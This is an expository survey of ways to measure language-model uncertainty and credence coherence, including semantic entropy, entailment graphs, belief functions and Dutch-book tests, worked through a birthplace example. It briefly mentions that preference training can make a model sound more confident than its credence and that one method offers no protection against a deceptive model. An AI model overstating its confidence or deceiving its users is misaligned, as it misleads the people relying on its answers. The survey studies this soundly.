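Even when every answer names a city, the frequencies depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours probable words. If each city is a single word to the model, sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a model that gives the four cities probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the frequencies are:

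| Temperature | Kyiv | Odesa | Lviv | Warsaw | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.91 |

The frequencies of sampled answers match the model's probabilities only at a temperature of 1. But Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors best at 0.5 on both datasets. If the model's probabilities are its credences, sampling at 0.5 understates its uncertainty.

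The model's own probabilities may not be credences either, since they measure how likely it is to produce certain words. Chen and colleagues point out that training on human preferences can push these probabilities away from true probabilities and towards a confident tone. A model could learn to answer "Kyiv" every time while its credence in Kyiv was only 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues add that their method does not protect against a deceptive model.

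If the assumption fails, semantic entropy can still predict errors, as it did on TriviaQA. The developer would then have to measure, on questions with known answers, how often the model is wrong at each level of entropy, and do so again for each new model, temperature or type of question. But the developer could no longer use the frequencies as credences when choosing what to assert. With J = 4, Dorst and Mandelkern's formula gives "Kyiv or Odesa" as the best guess for credences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the developer instead used the frequencies from the same model at a temperature of 0.5, the best guess would be "Kyiv".

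## Measures that keep one-way entailment

Semantic entropy uses the classifier's judgements only to group equivalent answers, so it puts "Kyiv" and "Ukraine" in different groups, just as it does "Kyiv" and "Warsaw". Several newer measures also use one-way entailment, and an older theory of evidence handles vague answers in a more principled way.

### Similarity tables and random walks

In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as from "house". They replace semantic entropy's groups of answers with a table of similarities between answers, called a kernel. The table must be symmetric, with a diagonal that sums to 1 and no negative eigenvalues. Kernel language entropy is the Shannon entropy of these eigenvalues, which physicists call von Neumann entropy.

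For two equally frequent answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 1 bit if s is 0, 0.81 bits if s is 0.5, and zero if s is 1. Semantic entropy is the special case in which equivalent answers have a similarity of 1 and all others have a similarity of 0.

The ten answers about the musician's birthplace were "Kyiv" four times, "Ukraine" three times, "Odesa" twice and "Warsaw" once. Their semantic entropy is 1.85 bits. If "Ukraine" has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the two Ukrainian cities and every other pair of different answers has a similarity of 0, kernel language entropy is 1.61 bits. Raising the 0.5 to 0.71 lowers the entropy to 1.26 bits. The similarity cannot go higher, because no valid kernel can make "Ukraine" very similar to two cities whose similarity to each other is 0.

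The symmetry of the table loses the direction of entailment. Compare two sets of answers, each given equally often:

- "Kyiv", "Odesa", "Ukraine"
- "Kyiv", "Ukraine", "Kyiv or Warsaw"

The answers in the top set cannot all be true, because "Kyiv" and "Odesa" exclude each other, while those in the bottom set are all true if the musician was born in Kyiv. But in both sets one answer is linked by entailment to the other two, so a kernel based only on entailment gives both sets the same entropy. Nikitin and colleagues usually also let similarity spread along the links, which makes "Kyiv" and "Odesa" somewhat similar through "Ukraine" even though they contradict each other.

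Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, treat the two directions of entailment separately. They draw an arrow from each answer to every other, weighted by the classifier's probability that the first entails the second. They then compute the eigenvalues λ of the random-walk Laplacian, a matrix that describes a random walk along the arrows, and add up 1 − λ wherever this is positive. The sum behaves like a count of distinct answers. It is 1 if all the answers are equivalent and n if none of the n answers entails another.

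In between, the direction of entailment can make the count rate a contradictory set of answers as less uncertain than a consistent one. If entailment is all or nothing and no two answers are equivalent, each answer contributes 1 divided by the number of answers it entails, including itself. "Kyiv", "Odesa" and "Ukraine" then get 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, while "Kyiv", "Ukraine" and "Kyiv or Warsaw" get 1/3 + 1 + 1 = 2.33. The first set scores lower, even though "Kyiv" and "Odesa" contradict each other, because a walk that follows entailments ends at the vaguest answers, and those count in full.

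Da and colleagues also add a symmetric measure of shared words to each arrow, which again makes the direction less clear. More usefully, they have a language model use the context to complete vague answers before comparing them. For the question "How many students became heroes?", one answer named three people and another said "three students". After completion, each answer contains both the names and the number.

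### The implication graph

Dong and colleagues use the direction of entailment to find the most specific answers. Their program first groups equivalent answers, as for semantic entropy. It then builds the implication graph by drawing an arrow from one group to another whenever the first entails the second. A root is a group that no arrow points to, so no other group in the sample is more specific than it. The graph always has at least one root, because groups that entailed each other in a circle would be equivalent and the program would have merged them.

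In the birthplace example, arrows lead from "Kyiv" and "Odesa" to "Ukraine", and "Warsaw" has no arrows. The roots are "Kyiv", "Odesa" and "Warsaw". Each root receives its own probability plus that of every group it entails, and the program rescales the totals to sum to 1:

support(root) = sum of p(group) over the root and all groups it entails

p(root) = support(root) ÷ sum of the supports of all roots

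implication graph entropy = −sum of p(root) × log p(root) over the roots.

| Root | Own probability | From "Ukraine" | Support | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| Odesa | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Warsaw | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The entropy of the last column is 1.30 bits. The measure also distinguishes the two models that both had a semantic entropy of 0.97 bits. If a model answers "Kyiv" six times and "Ukraine" four times, "Kyiv" is the only root and the entropy is zero. If the four other answers are "Odesa" instead of "Ukraine", the entropy stays at 0.97 bits.

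But the formula counts the 0.3 for "Ukraine" twice, once for Kyiv and once for Odesa. The supports therefore sum to 1.3, and rescaling lowers Warsaw from 0.1 to 0.08 even though no answer has counted against it. The effect can be much larger. Suppose a model answers "Europe" 90 times, "Kyiv" 9 times and "Warsaw" once. Kyiv's support is 0.99 and Warsaw's is 0.91, so the entropy is almost 1 bit, as if the two cities were equally likely. If the program split the 0.9 for "Europe" between the two cities in proportion to their specific answers, the entropy would be 0.47 bits.

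Dong and colleagues prove that their measure is zero exactly when there is one root. A model that answers "Ukraine" nine times and "Kyiv" once therefore counts as completely certain. The measure treats the nine "Ukraine" answers as support for "Kyiv", although they fit Odesa or Lviv just as well. The score would also be zero if the tenth answer were "Odesa" instead.

### Penalizing roots that exclude each other

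Two roots need not conflict. Nikitin and colleagues use the question "Which scientists contributed to probability theory?", to which "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace" are both good answers. To separate such cases from real conflict, Dong and colleagues build a second graph, the incompatibility graph, which links any two roots that cannot both be true. The incompatibility score is the share of all pairs of roots that have such a link, and the final measure is

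logical graph uncertainty = (1 + incompatibility score) × implication graph entropy.

Dong and colleagues multiply instead of adding so that a model with only one root keeps a score of zero. In the birthplace example, all three roots exclude one another, so the incompatibility score is 1 and the result is 2 × 1.30 = 2.59 bits. This is more than the semantic entropy of 1.85 bits, although they designed the measure to stop semantic entropy from overstating uncertainty. It is also more than the 2 bits of a model with equal credences in all four cities.

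On a partition every pair of roots has a link, so the measure is twice the Shannon entropy. For "Kyiv" six times and "Odesa" four times, it is 1.94 bits instead of 0.97. The doubling doesn't matter if a developer only wants to rank questions by uncertainty, but the result no longer relates to the number of yes-or-no questions in a guessing game. Dong and colleagues state that their measure reduces exactly to semantic entropy when no answer entails another, but this is true only if all the answers are compatible.

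### How well it predicts errors

Dong and colleagues tested logical graph uncertainty on four sets of questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD, the biomedical BioASQ, and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. GPT-3.5 judged which answers were correct. Of six measures ranked by AUROC across models and datasets, logical graph uncertainty had an average rank of 1.54, kernel language entropy 1.63 and semantic entropy 3.08. The new measure clearly outperformed semantic entropy but was only slightly better than kernel language entropy, though it has the practical advantage of having no settings to tune.

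It also tended to gain more over semantic entropy where more questions had answers that entailed one another, with a correlation of 0.57. That supports the idea behind the measure. But Dong and colleagues also tested simpler versions, and these suggest that the entailments themselves contribute less than the contradictions. "Roots only" in the table takes the entropy of the roots' own probabilities and ignores vaguer answers:

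| Measure (AUROC) | Llama-2-7b, SQuAD | Falcon-7b-instruct, BioASQ | Falcon-7b-instruct, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.678 | 0.681 |
| Roots only | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.721 |
| Implication graph entropy | 0.712 | 0.710 | 0.735 |
| Logical graph uncertainty | 0.748 | 0.726 | 0.752 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.732 |

Ignoring the vaguer answers already improves on semantic entropy. Passing their probability on to the roots helps in one of the three cases and slightly hurts in the other two. The penalty for contradictions helps in all three. Each figure has a 95 percent interval of about ±0.05, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

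The measure did worse than semantic entropy for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, scoring 0.862 against 0.866, although Dong and colleagues write that it never does worse.

They also checked whether their classifier's judgements were consistent. In 97.0 percent of the 4,863 cases where it judged that A entails B and B entails C, it also judged that A entails C. When it found a contradiction between two answers, it also found one when the order was reversed 92.8 percent of the time. The graphs need high consistency to make sense, but consistent judgements can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labelled every pair "entails" would score 100 percent on the first check.

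### A model as a mixture of views

One could also ask how strongly a model takes one claim to imply another. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, describe a language model as a mixture of views, each of which makes every basic claim true or false and has its own probability. They define the probability that f entails g as

1 − the total probability of the views in which f is true and g is false.

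If the views are the four cities with credences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, "Kyiv" entails "Ukraine" with probability 1 and "Ukraine" entails "Kyiv" with probability 0.6, so the definition keeps the direction of entailment. But "Warsaw" entails "Kyiv" with probability 0.9, because the only view in which "Warsaw" is true and "Kyiv" is false has probability 0.1. By this definition, any improbable claim entails every other claim with high probability. The conditional probability of "Kyiv" given "Warsaw" is 0, which describes their relation far better.

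Wu and colleagues put a neutral sentence before a question and measure how much the distribution of the model's answers changes, rather than estimating this probability directly. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. A model gets a high score if its answers stay the same.

This score predicted correct answers to arithmetic problems with an average AUROC of 0.917 across 16 models, compared with 0.861 for agreement among answers to the unchanged question. On high-school statistics questions, the figures were only 0.597 and 0.577. These results support testing a model in several contexts, but they do not test the entailment formula, because the score compares two sets of answers to the same question and has no direction.

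### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster (1967) and Glenn Shafer (1976) developed a theory in which evidence can support a set of possibilities without favouring any of them. A mass function assigns weights to sets, and the weights sum to 1. The ten answers give these masses:

- 0.4 to {Kyiv}
- 0.3 to {Kyiv, Odesa, Lviv}
- 0.2 to {Odesa}
- 0.1 to {Warsaw}

*Plausible reasoning from spatial observations* (2013) gives the standard definitions of belief and plausibility. The belief in a claim is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely within it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap with it. Applied to answers, belief is the share of answers that entail the claim, and plausibility is the share compatible with it.

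| Claim | Belief | Plausibility | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Odesa | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lviv | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Warsaw | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kyiv or Odesa | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Ukraine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest credences that fit the answers. Beliefs themselves do not obey the axioms for credences. The belief in "Kyiv" is 0.4 and the belief in "not Kyiv" is 0.3, which add up to 0.7 instead of 1 because the other 0.3 belongs to answers that don't settle the question. The last column divides each mass equally among the members of its set, which gives back the credences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Philippe Smets called this equal split pignistic probability and proposed using it for making decisions.

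Two of the measures for language models use these quantities under other names. Dong and colleagues give "Kyiv" a support of 0.7, which is its plausibility, the highest credence that fits the answers. Treating this number as the amount of evidence for Kyiv is therefore misleading.

In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) first measure belief in a claim as the share of a model's responses that entail it. They then draw a graph that links each response to the claims it entails, and find that a claim's average distance from everything else in the graph predicts whether it is true better than the share does. But when they collect claims from several responses, they drop any claim that an earlier one entails. If "Kyiv" comes up before "Ukraine", they drop "Ukraine". A filter that keeps only claims with a share above 0.8 would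 then delete "Kyiv", at 0.4, and leave no claim about the birthplace, although "Ukraine" has a share of 0.9.

### Conflict, vagueness and the dispute over their total

Belief functions separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single list of credences combines. Answers can conflict, as "Kyiv" and "Odesa" do, or be vague, as "Ukraine" is. Vagueness is usually measured by non-specificity, the average logarithm of the sets' sizes, weighted by their masses. Only the set for "Ukraine" has more than one member. It has three members and a mass of 0.3, so the non-specificity is 0.3 × log₂ 3 = 0.48 bits. Klir (2013), in *A Note on the Measure of Discord*, describes non-specificity as the natural generalization of Ralph Hartley's measure, which is the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

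Researchers disagree more about how to measure conflict. The simplest option, which Nguyen proposed, is the Shannon entropy of the masses. For the ten answers this is the semantic entropy, 1.85 bits, and it treats "Kyiv" and "Ukraine" as conflicting. Ronald Yager's measure replaces minus the log of each set's mass with minus the log of its plausibility:

0.4 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.78 bits.

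Compatible answers now add no conflict, so a model that says only "Kyiv" and "Ukraine" gets zero.

Another measure, discord, lies between these two. It treats "Ukraine" as two-thirds in conflict with "Kyiv", because two of its three cities are not Kyiv. Klir had used discord in a measure of total uncertainty but came to see it as conceptually defective, because a claim should not conflict with another claim that entails it. Researchers later made the same point about one-way entailment against semantic entropy.

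The next disagreement is over how to combine conflict and vagueness into a total. The table compares the ten answers with those of a model that always says "Europe" and a model that names each of the four cities a quarter of the time:

| Measure (bits) | Ten answers | Always "Europe" | Each city equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen: entropy of the masses | 1.85 | 0 | 2 |
| Yager: conflict | 0.78 | 0 | 2 |
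| Non-specificity | 0.48 | 2 | 0 |
| Klir and Ramer: discord + non-specificity | 1.60 | 2 | 2 |
| Jiroušek and Shenoy: entropy of rescaled plausibilities + non-specificity | 2.22 | 4 | 2 |

*Toward a Characterization of Uncertainty Measure for the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) lists eight requirements for a measure of total uncertainty. It proves that any measure that meets them equals Shannon entropy when all the mass is on one-member sets, and Hartley's measure when all the mass is on a single set. These results fix the total at 2 bits in the last two columns but don't determine it in the first.

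Jiroušek and Shenoy reject even the 2 bits for "Europe". *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) reviews the properties they want from a total and finds that Klir and Ramer's measure has all but one of them. The measure gives complete ignorance the same value as equal odds, but Jiroušek and Shenoy think ignorance should have a higher value. They have a good reason, since someone who knows that a coin is fair knows more than someone who has no idea how it is weighted. But their total for "Europe" is 4 bits, although two yes-or-no questions can identify one of four cities.

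*Fractal-based Belief Entropy* (2020) argues for defining the total first and then dividing it into conflict and non-specificity, instead of adding the two parts. The parts are more useful to a developer than any total. If a model's answers are vague, the developer can ask it for the city, but if they conflict, asking for more detail won't help and someone has to check the answer.

### Belief functions inside language models

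In *Random-Set Large Language Models*, Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) train language models to output a belief function for the next token (a word or part of a word) instead of a probability for each token. Their example is "Joe likes to play", which a model might continue with "baseball" or "basketball". Equal probabilities could mean that both words are right or that the model doesn't know which is right. A belief function can distinguish these cases by giving a mass of 0.5 to each word in the first case and all the mass to the pair in the second.

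A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has too many subsets to handle, so Mubashar and colleagues use only single tokens and clusters of similar ones. Their method therefore represents uncertainty between words but not entailment between whole answers, and a cluster may not match any claim a person would make. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies Dempster–Shafer theory to models that also process images.

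Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, get lower and upper probabilities by fine-tuning several versions of one model on the same data and recording the lowest and highest probability that any version gives to each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers that this comparison has not ruled out. It committed to an answer on 73 to 91 percent of multiple-choice questions, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were correct.

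We can apply the same rule to the beliefs and plausibilities in the birthplace example. Kyiv's belief of 0.4 is higher than the plausibilities of Lviv (0.3) and Warsaw (0.1) but lower than that of Odesa (0.5), so the rule returns "Kyiv or Odesa". This uses the vague answers correctly. The system of Manchingal and colleagues would not do so by itself, because it groups free-text answers by equivalence and so separates "Kyiv" from "Ukraine".

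### Comparing the measures

None of these measures fully passes the five tests set out at the start. One test is that equivalent answers get the same value. The implication graph passes it to the extent that its classifier is reliable. The method of Da and colleagues fails it because it counts shared words, and "Ukraine" and "not Warsaw" have none. Belief functions pass automatically because they apply to sets of possibilities, and equivalent answers describe the same set. They also never give a claim a higher belief or plausibility than a claim it entails, since any answer that entails "Kyiv" also entails "Ukraine", and any answer compatible with "Kyiv" is also compatible with "Ukraine".

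A redundant answer changes all the totals. Adding one "Europe" to the ten answers raises semantic entropy from 1.85 to 2.12 bits and implication graph entropy from 1.30 to 1.41 bits. It lowers Yager's conflict from 0.78 to 0.59 bits and raises non-specificity from 0.48 to 0.61 bits. These changes are reasonable if the model answered "Europe" because it was uncertain about the city, but not if it was only giving a brief answer.

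The Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox recurs when an answer is contradictory. A contradictory answer entails every other answer, so by definition it is the only root of the implication graph. It therefore receives all the probability, and the uncertainty drops to zero. One "Kyiv, and not in Ukraine" among the ten answers would make the model look completely certain. In practice the classifier would probably fail to detect that this answer entails "Warsaw", and that error would prevent the false certainty. Belief functions avoid the problem because the usual definition gives the empty set no mass, so the developer has to remove contradictory answers first.

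The implication graph is easier to compute from free text because it needs only the sampled answers, but it gives no probability to Lviv, which was not among them. Belief functions also need a list of the possibilities that each vague answer covers. If the developer added Kharkiv and Dnipro to the Ukrainian cities, non-specificity would rise from 0.48 to 0.70 bits, and the equal split would lower Kyiv's probability from 0.5 to 0.46.

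The measures also rest on different assumptions about why a model gives a vague answer, as two simple cases show:

| Measure | "Kyiv" 6, "Ukraine" 4 | "Kyiv" 6, "Odesa" 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Kernel language entropy, similarity 0.5 (bits) | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Directed entailment graph (count) | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Implication graph entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.97 |
| Logical graph uncertainty (bits) | 0 | 1.94 |
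| Yager's conflict (bits) | 0 | 0.97 |
| Non-specificity (bits) | 0.63 | 0 |
| Entropy after an equal split (bits) | 1.10 | 0.97 |

The implication graph treats "Ukraine" as a shorter way of saying "Kyiv", while the equal split treats it as ignorance of the city. Either could be right, because a model that is certain of Kyiv and a model that often doesn't know the city can give the same ten answers. No formula applied to those answers can tell the two models apart. To find out, a developer has to ask the model "in which city?" each time it says "Ukraine".

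## Do models' confidences respect entailment?

Before measuring how unsure a model is, a developer has to check whether its confidences respect entailment, because entropy is defined only for a probability distribution and incoherent confidences don't fit one. For example, if a model gives "Kyiv" 0.6 and "Ukraine" only 0.5, no probability distribution over the four cities matches both numbers.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

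The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit, against them. Using the one-dollar tickets from Ramsey's argument, a bettor can make one against this model by selling it a Kyiv ticket for 60 cents and buying a Ukraine ticket from it for 50. The model loses at least 10 cents wherever the musician was born.

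Respecting entailment is necessary for coherence but not sufficient. Suppose a model assigns credences of 0.5 to "Kyiv", 0.3 to "Odesa" and 0.9 to "Kyiv or Odesa". These respect entailment because the combined claim gets more credence than either city, but it should get exactly 0.8, since the two answers can't both be right. If each ticket pays $1 when its claim is true, a bettor could buy tickets on both cities from the model for 80 cents in total, sell it a ticket on the combined claim for 90 cents, and keep the 10-cent difference whatever the answer is.

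The size of the certain profit shows how incoherent the credences are. A bettor could multiply any profit by betting more, so *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the total stake to one ticket, which can be divided among the claims. Half a ticket on "Kyiv" and half on "Ukraine" guarantee a profit of 5 cents. The model's credences are also 0.05 away from the nearest coherent ones, which are 0.55 for both claims, when distance is measured by the largest change to any single credence.

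The guaranteed profit always equals the distance. If the prices were 0.55 and 0.55, no bet would have a positive expected profit according to those credences. Moving each price by at most 0.05 can add at most 5 cents to the expected profit on one ticket, and a guaranteed profit cannot exceed an expected one, so the guaranteed profit is never larger than the distance. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that some set of bets always reaches this limit.

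### Two-step questions

Matta and colleagues tested entailment with questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions. A two-step example would be "In which country is the city where the musician was born?" The first step is to find the city, say Kyiv, and the second is to answer "In which country is Kyiv?" Matta and colleagues reason that answering the whole question requires answering the second step, so a model should be at least as confident about the second step alone as about the whole question.

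They measured the confidence of a reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, in the three ways that Keeling and Street distinguish: its stated confidence, the probability it gave to the word "True", and the agreement among 16 sampled answers, which a judge model grouped by meaning. For each question, they used the highest confidence that any of its answers received.

The model was more confident about the whole question than about its second step in 31.0 percent of cases when confidence was measured by sample agreement, but in only 4.9 percent with stated confidence. The lower rate is not evidence of coherence, because nearly all the stated confidences were close to 1. If they were all exactly 1, the model could never be more confident about the whole question than about a step. Stated confidences in different answers to the same question were clearly incoherent. They should sum to 1, but their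 sum was off by 5.06 on average.

Sample agreement showed the most violations of entailment, but it was also the best calibrated of the three methods, meaning that its confidence most closely matched how often the answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.70 for the "True" probability.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be incoherent, because errors on different claims can cancel out. Suppose a model names the birth city and country of 100 musicians, giving each city a probability of 0.6 and each country 0.5. It is right about both for 60 musicians and wrong about both for the other 40. It also gives 0.5 to 100 unrelated claims, of which 40 are true. Of the claims at 0.6, 60 percent are true, and of the 200 claims at 0.5, exactly half are true. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a bettor could make a certain profit on every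 musician because the model rates each city as more likely than the country that contains it.

### Problems with the two-step test

A right answer to the whole question does not strictly entail a right answer to the second step. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure that a musician was born in Ukraine but doesn't know in which village. If someone names the village without mentioning her, the model may be only 60 percent sure that the village is in Ukraine. These credences are coherent, but the test would count them as a violation. Matta and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that answering a two-step question correctly means getting both steps right. The inequality would follow from that definition, but their measure compares only final answers, and a model can reach the right country without knowing the village.

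The test also uses the model's top answers, whether or not they are correct. If the model gives Warsaw as the musician's birthplace, it will answer "Poland" to the whole question and "Ukraine" to the second step, which asks what country Kyiv is in. "She was born in Poland" does not entail "Kyiv is in Ukraine", so coherence does not require higher confidence in the second answer. The paper's appendix also confusingly describes the shorter question as the first step instead of the second.

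The law of total probability would be a better basis for a two-step test, because it counts every route to the answer:

P(Ukraine) = sum over all places of P(place) × P(Ukraine given that place).

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests this law on seven frontier models, using intermediate facts that the models have to infer from context. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models. Persistent violations were tied to particular items, were unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and were a sign that the model's probabilities were wrong.

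Sampling noise could also account for a large part of the 31 percent. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 80 percent of the time to both the whole question and the second step. That is coherent, but with 16 samples of each, measured confidence would be higher on the whole question in 41 percent of cases by chance. If the true rates were 70 percent for the whole question and 80 percent for the second step, this would still happen in 19 percent of cases. The effect is smaller when a model nearly always gives the same answer, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the 31 percent is noise.

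Matta and colleagues conclude that noise is not the cause, because taking more samples did not remove the violations. But that check covered only calibration and sensitivity to wording, not entailment. They could test for noise directly by sampling two batches of 16 answers to the same question and counting how often the first batch shows more agreement than the second.

The reported violation rates for five other models range from 14 to 40 percent. The standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points imply that each rate is based on only about 14 to 40 questions.

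### Narrower and broader versions of a claim

A simpler test uses claims written so that one entails another. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) had GPT-4o write 517 claims of uncertain truth, each with a more specific and a more general version, and checked them by hand. One claim is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Its more general version also allows the averages to be equal.

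Seven models rated 400 of these claims, or 100 in the case of GPT-4o, and Freedman and Toni averaged five ratings of each. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model put in the right order:

| Model | Specific below original | General above original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 61.8 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3 | 59.5 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.0 | 74.8 |
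| Mixtral | 54.8 | 73.8 |
| Gemma | 45.2 | 51.5 |

This test is stricter than the probability axioms because it counts equal ratings as failures. Freedman and Toni argue that there is always some chance that the general claim is true and the specific one false, so their probabilities should differ. That is true, but a model that answers in round numbers may rate both claims at 90 percent when their probabilities differ by only one point. The table combines such ties with cases where the model rated the specific claim higher, so GPT-4o may have made that error in fewer than 34 percent of cases.

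Ties probably explain some of the failures. When Freedman and Toni instead averaged the five numbers GPT-4o was most likely to give, weighted by their probabilities, its scores rose to 76 and 83 percent. This method gives finer values, which should produce fewer ties. The remaining reversals resemble the Linda error. A model could make them by rating how good a guess a claim is, as Dorst and Mandelkern suggest people do. All seven models are from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

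### Allowing for small errors

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses a more lenient test. It covers about 160 texts, each of which has exactly one of three labels, such as "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". "The label is neutral" entails "the label is not contradiction", and the paper counts a violation only if a model's credence in the second statement is more than 0.05 below its credence in the first. Violations occurred in 8.4 percent of checks for Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, and in 14.5 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's two answers to a repeated question differed by only 0.012 on average, so noise is unlikely to explain most of its violations.

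Both models did worse on other axioms. The probabilities of the three labels summed to 1.14 on average for Jev and 0.71 for Qwen. When Li and colleagues used the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no", Qwen also answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked Qwen to write down its probabilities instead, it rejected both statements in only 10 pairs but accepted both in 47. So the way a developer measures a model's confidence can change the direction of the error.

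The strictest test is in Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained classifiers on the internal activations of 12 open models to estimate the probability that a statement P is true, false or neither. "Neither" is for statements about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. They did the same for sentences of the form "Given x, P". By their definition, such a sentence is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise it has the same status as P. Coherence then requires four inequalities:

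- P("Given x, P" is true) ≤ P(P is true)
- P("Given x, P" is false) ≤ P(P is false)
- P(x is false) ≤ P("Given x, P" is neither)
- P("Given x, P" is neither) ≤ P(P is neither) + P(x is false)

Each is a case of the rule that credence in a claim must not exceed credence in anything the claim entails. For example, P is true whenever "Given x, P" is true, so credence in P must be at least as high as credence in "Given x, P".

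For any model and subject, at most 0.21 percent of pairs met all four conditions. But Dies and colleagues allowed an error of only one hundred-millionth, and the conditions leave very little room. Adding the inequalities other than the third shows that their combined slack equals the probability that x is false. If that probability is 0.01, the probabilities that "Given x, P" is true and that it is false can fall short of those for P by at most 0.01 in total. The estimates come from two separately trained classifiers, which would rarely agree that closely.

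The results look very different when measured by distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. The median distance was 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the definitions of words. Distance here is the root-mean-square change per probability, rather than the largest single change. A developer who only needs rough credences could accept errors of this size. However, Dies and colleagues trained the classifier for "Given x, P" on labels that followed their definition, so the small distances may partly reflect that training rather than the models' own coherence.

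### Testing every bet at once

Andrews and Sarkar measured distance from coherence by computing the best Dutch book against each model's forecasts. They showed each model 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in each of four ranges, and in combinations of them. Like the four cities, the four ranges give 16 propositions, or 14 without the tautology and the contradiction. The model answered each question in a separate session.

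In one case, it gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. This respects entailment, but the combined range should have had 0.7833, the sum of the two. A bettor needs three bets to exploit the gap of 0.0334, so the certain profit per unit of stake is a third of that, 0.011.

Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The test detects any incoherence among the 14 claims, however small, but the size of the profit shows whether it matters. Rounding can account for at most 0.00005. The result also depends on which claims the developer asks about, since adding a claim can raise the profit but never lower it.

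Irrelevant remarks by the person asking made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent. Mentioning having had coffee that morning increased incoherence, and remarks such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" increased it most, by as much as a factor of ten. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95 percent of cases. Unlike in the two-step test, there is good evidence here that sampling noise was not the main cause of the incoherence.

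### Making credences coherent

The easiest remedy is to ask about related claims together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one request, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce. This only works if the developer already knows which claims are related, and it may not work for every model. Li and colleagues put all ten of their questions about a text in one request to Jev, and the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, the same as before.

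A developer can also replace the model's credences with the nearest coherent ones, a method called projection. This changes 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.55, and it lowers the Brier penalty wherever the musician was born:

| Birthplace | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Odesa or Lviv | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Warsaw | 0.610 | 0.605 |

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier theorem that this always happens when "nearest" is measured by Euclidean distance. The penalty falls by at least the square of that distance, which here is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

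Still, projection can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a model gives a true claim 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in another, projection changes both to 0.45, and a developer who accepts claims above 0.5 would now reject both. In Dragonevskiy's test on a small model, projection raised accuracy from 52.7 to 61.2 percent on claims paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50.0 to 46.8 percent on paraphrases. Projection also doesn't identify which credence was mistaken.

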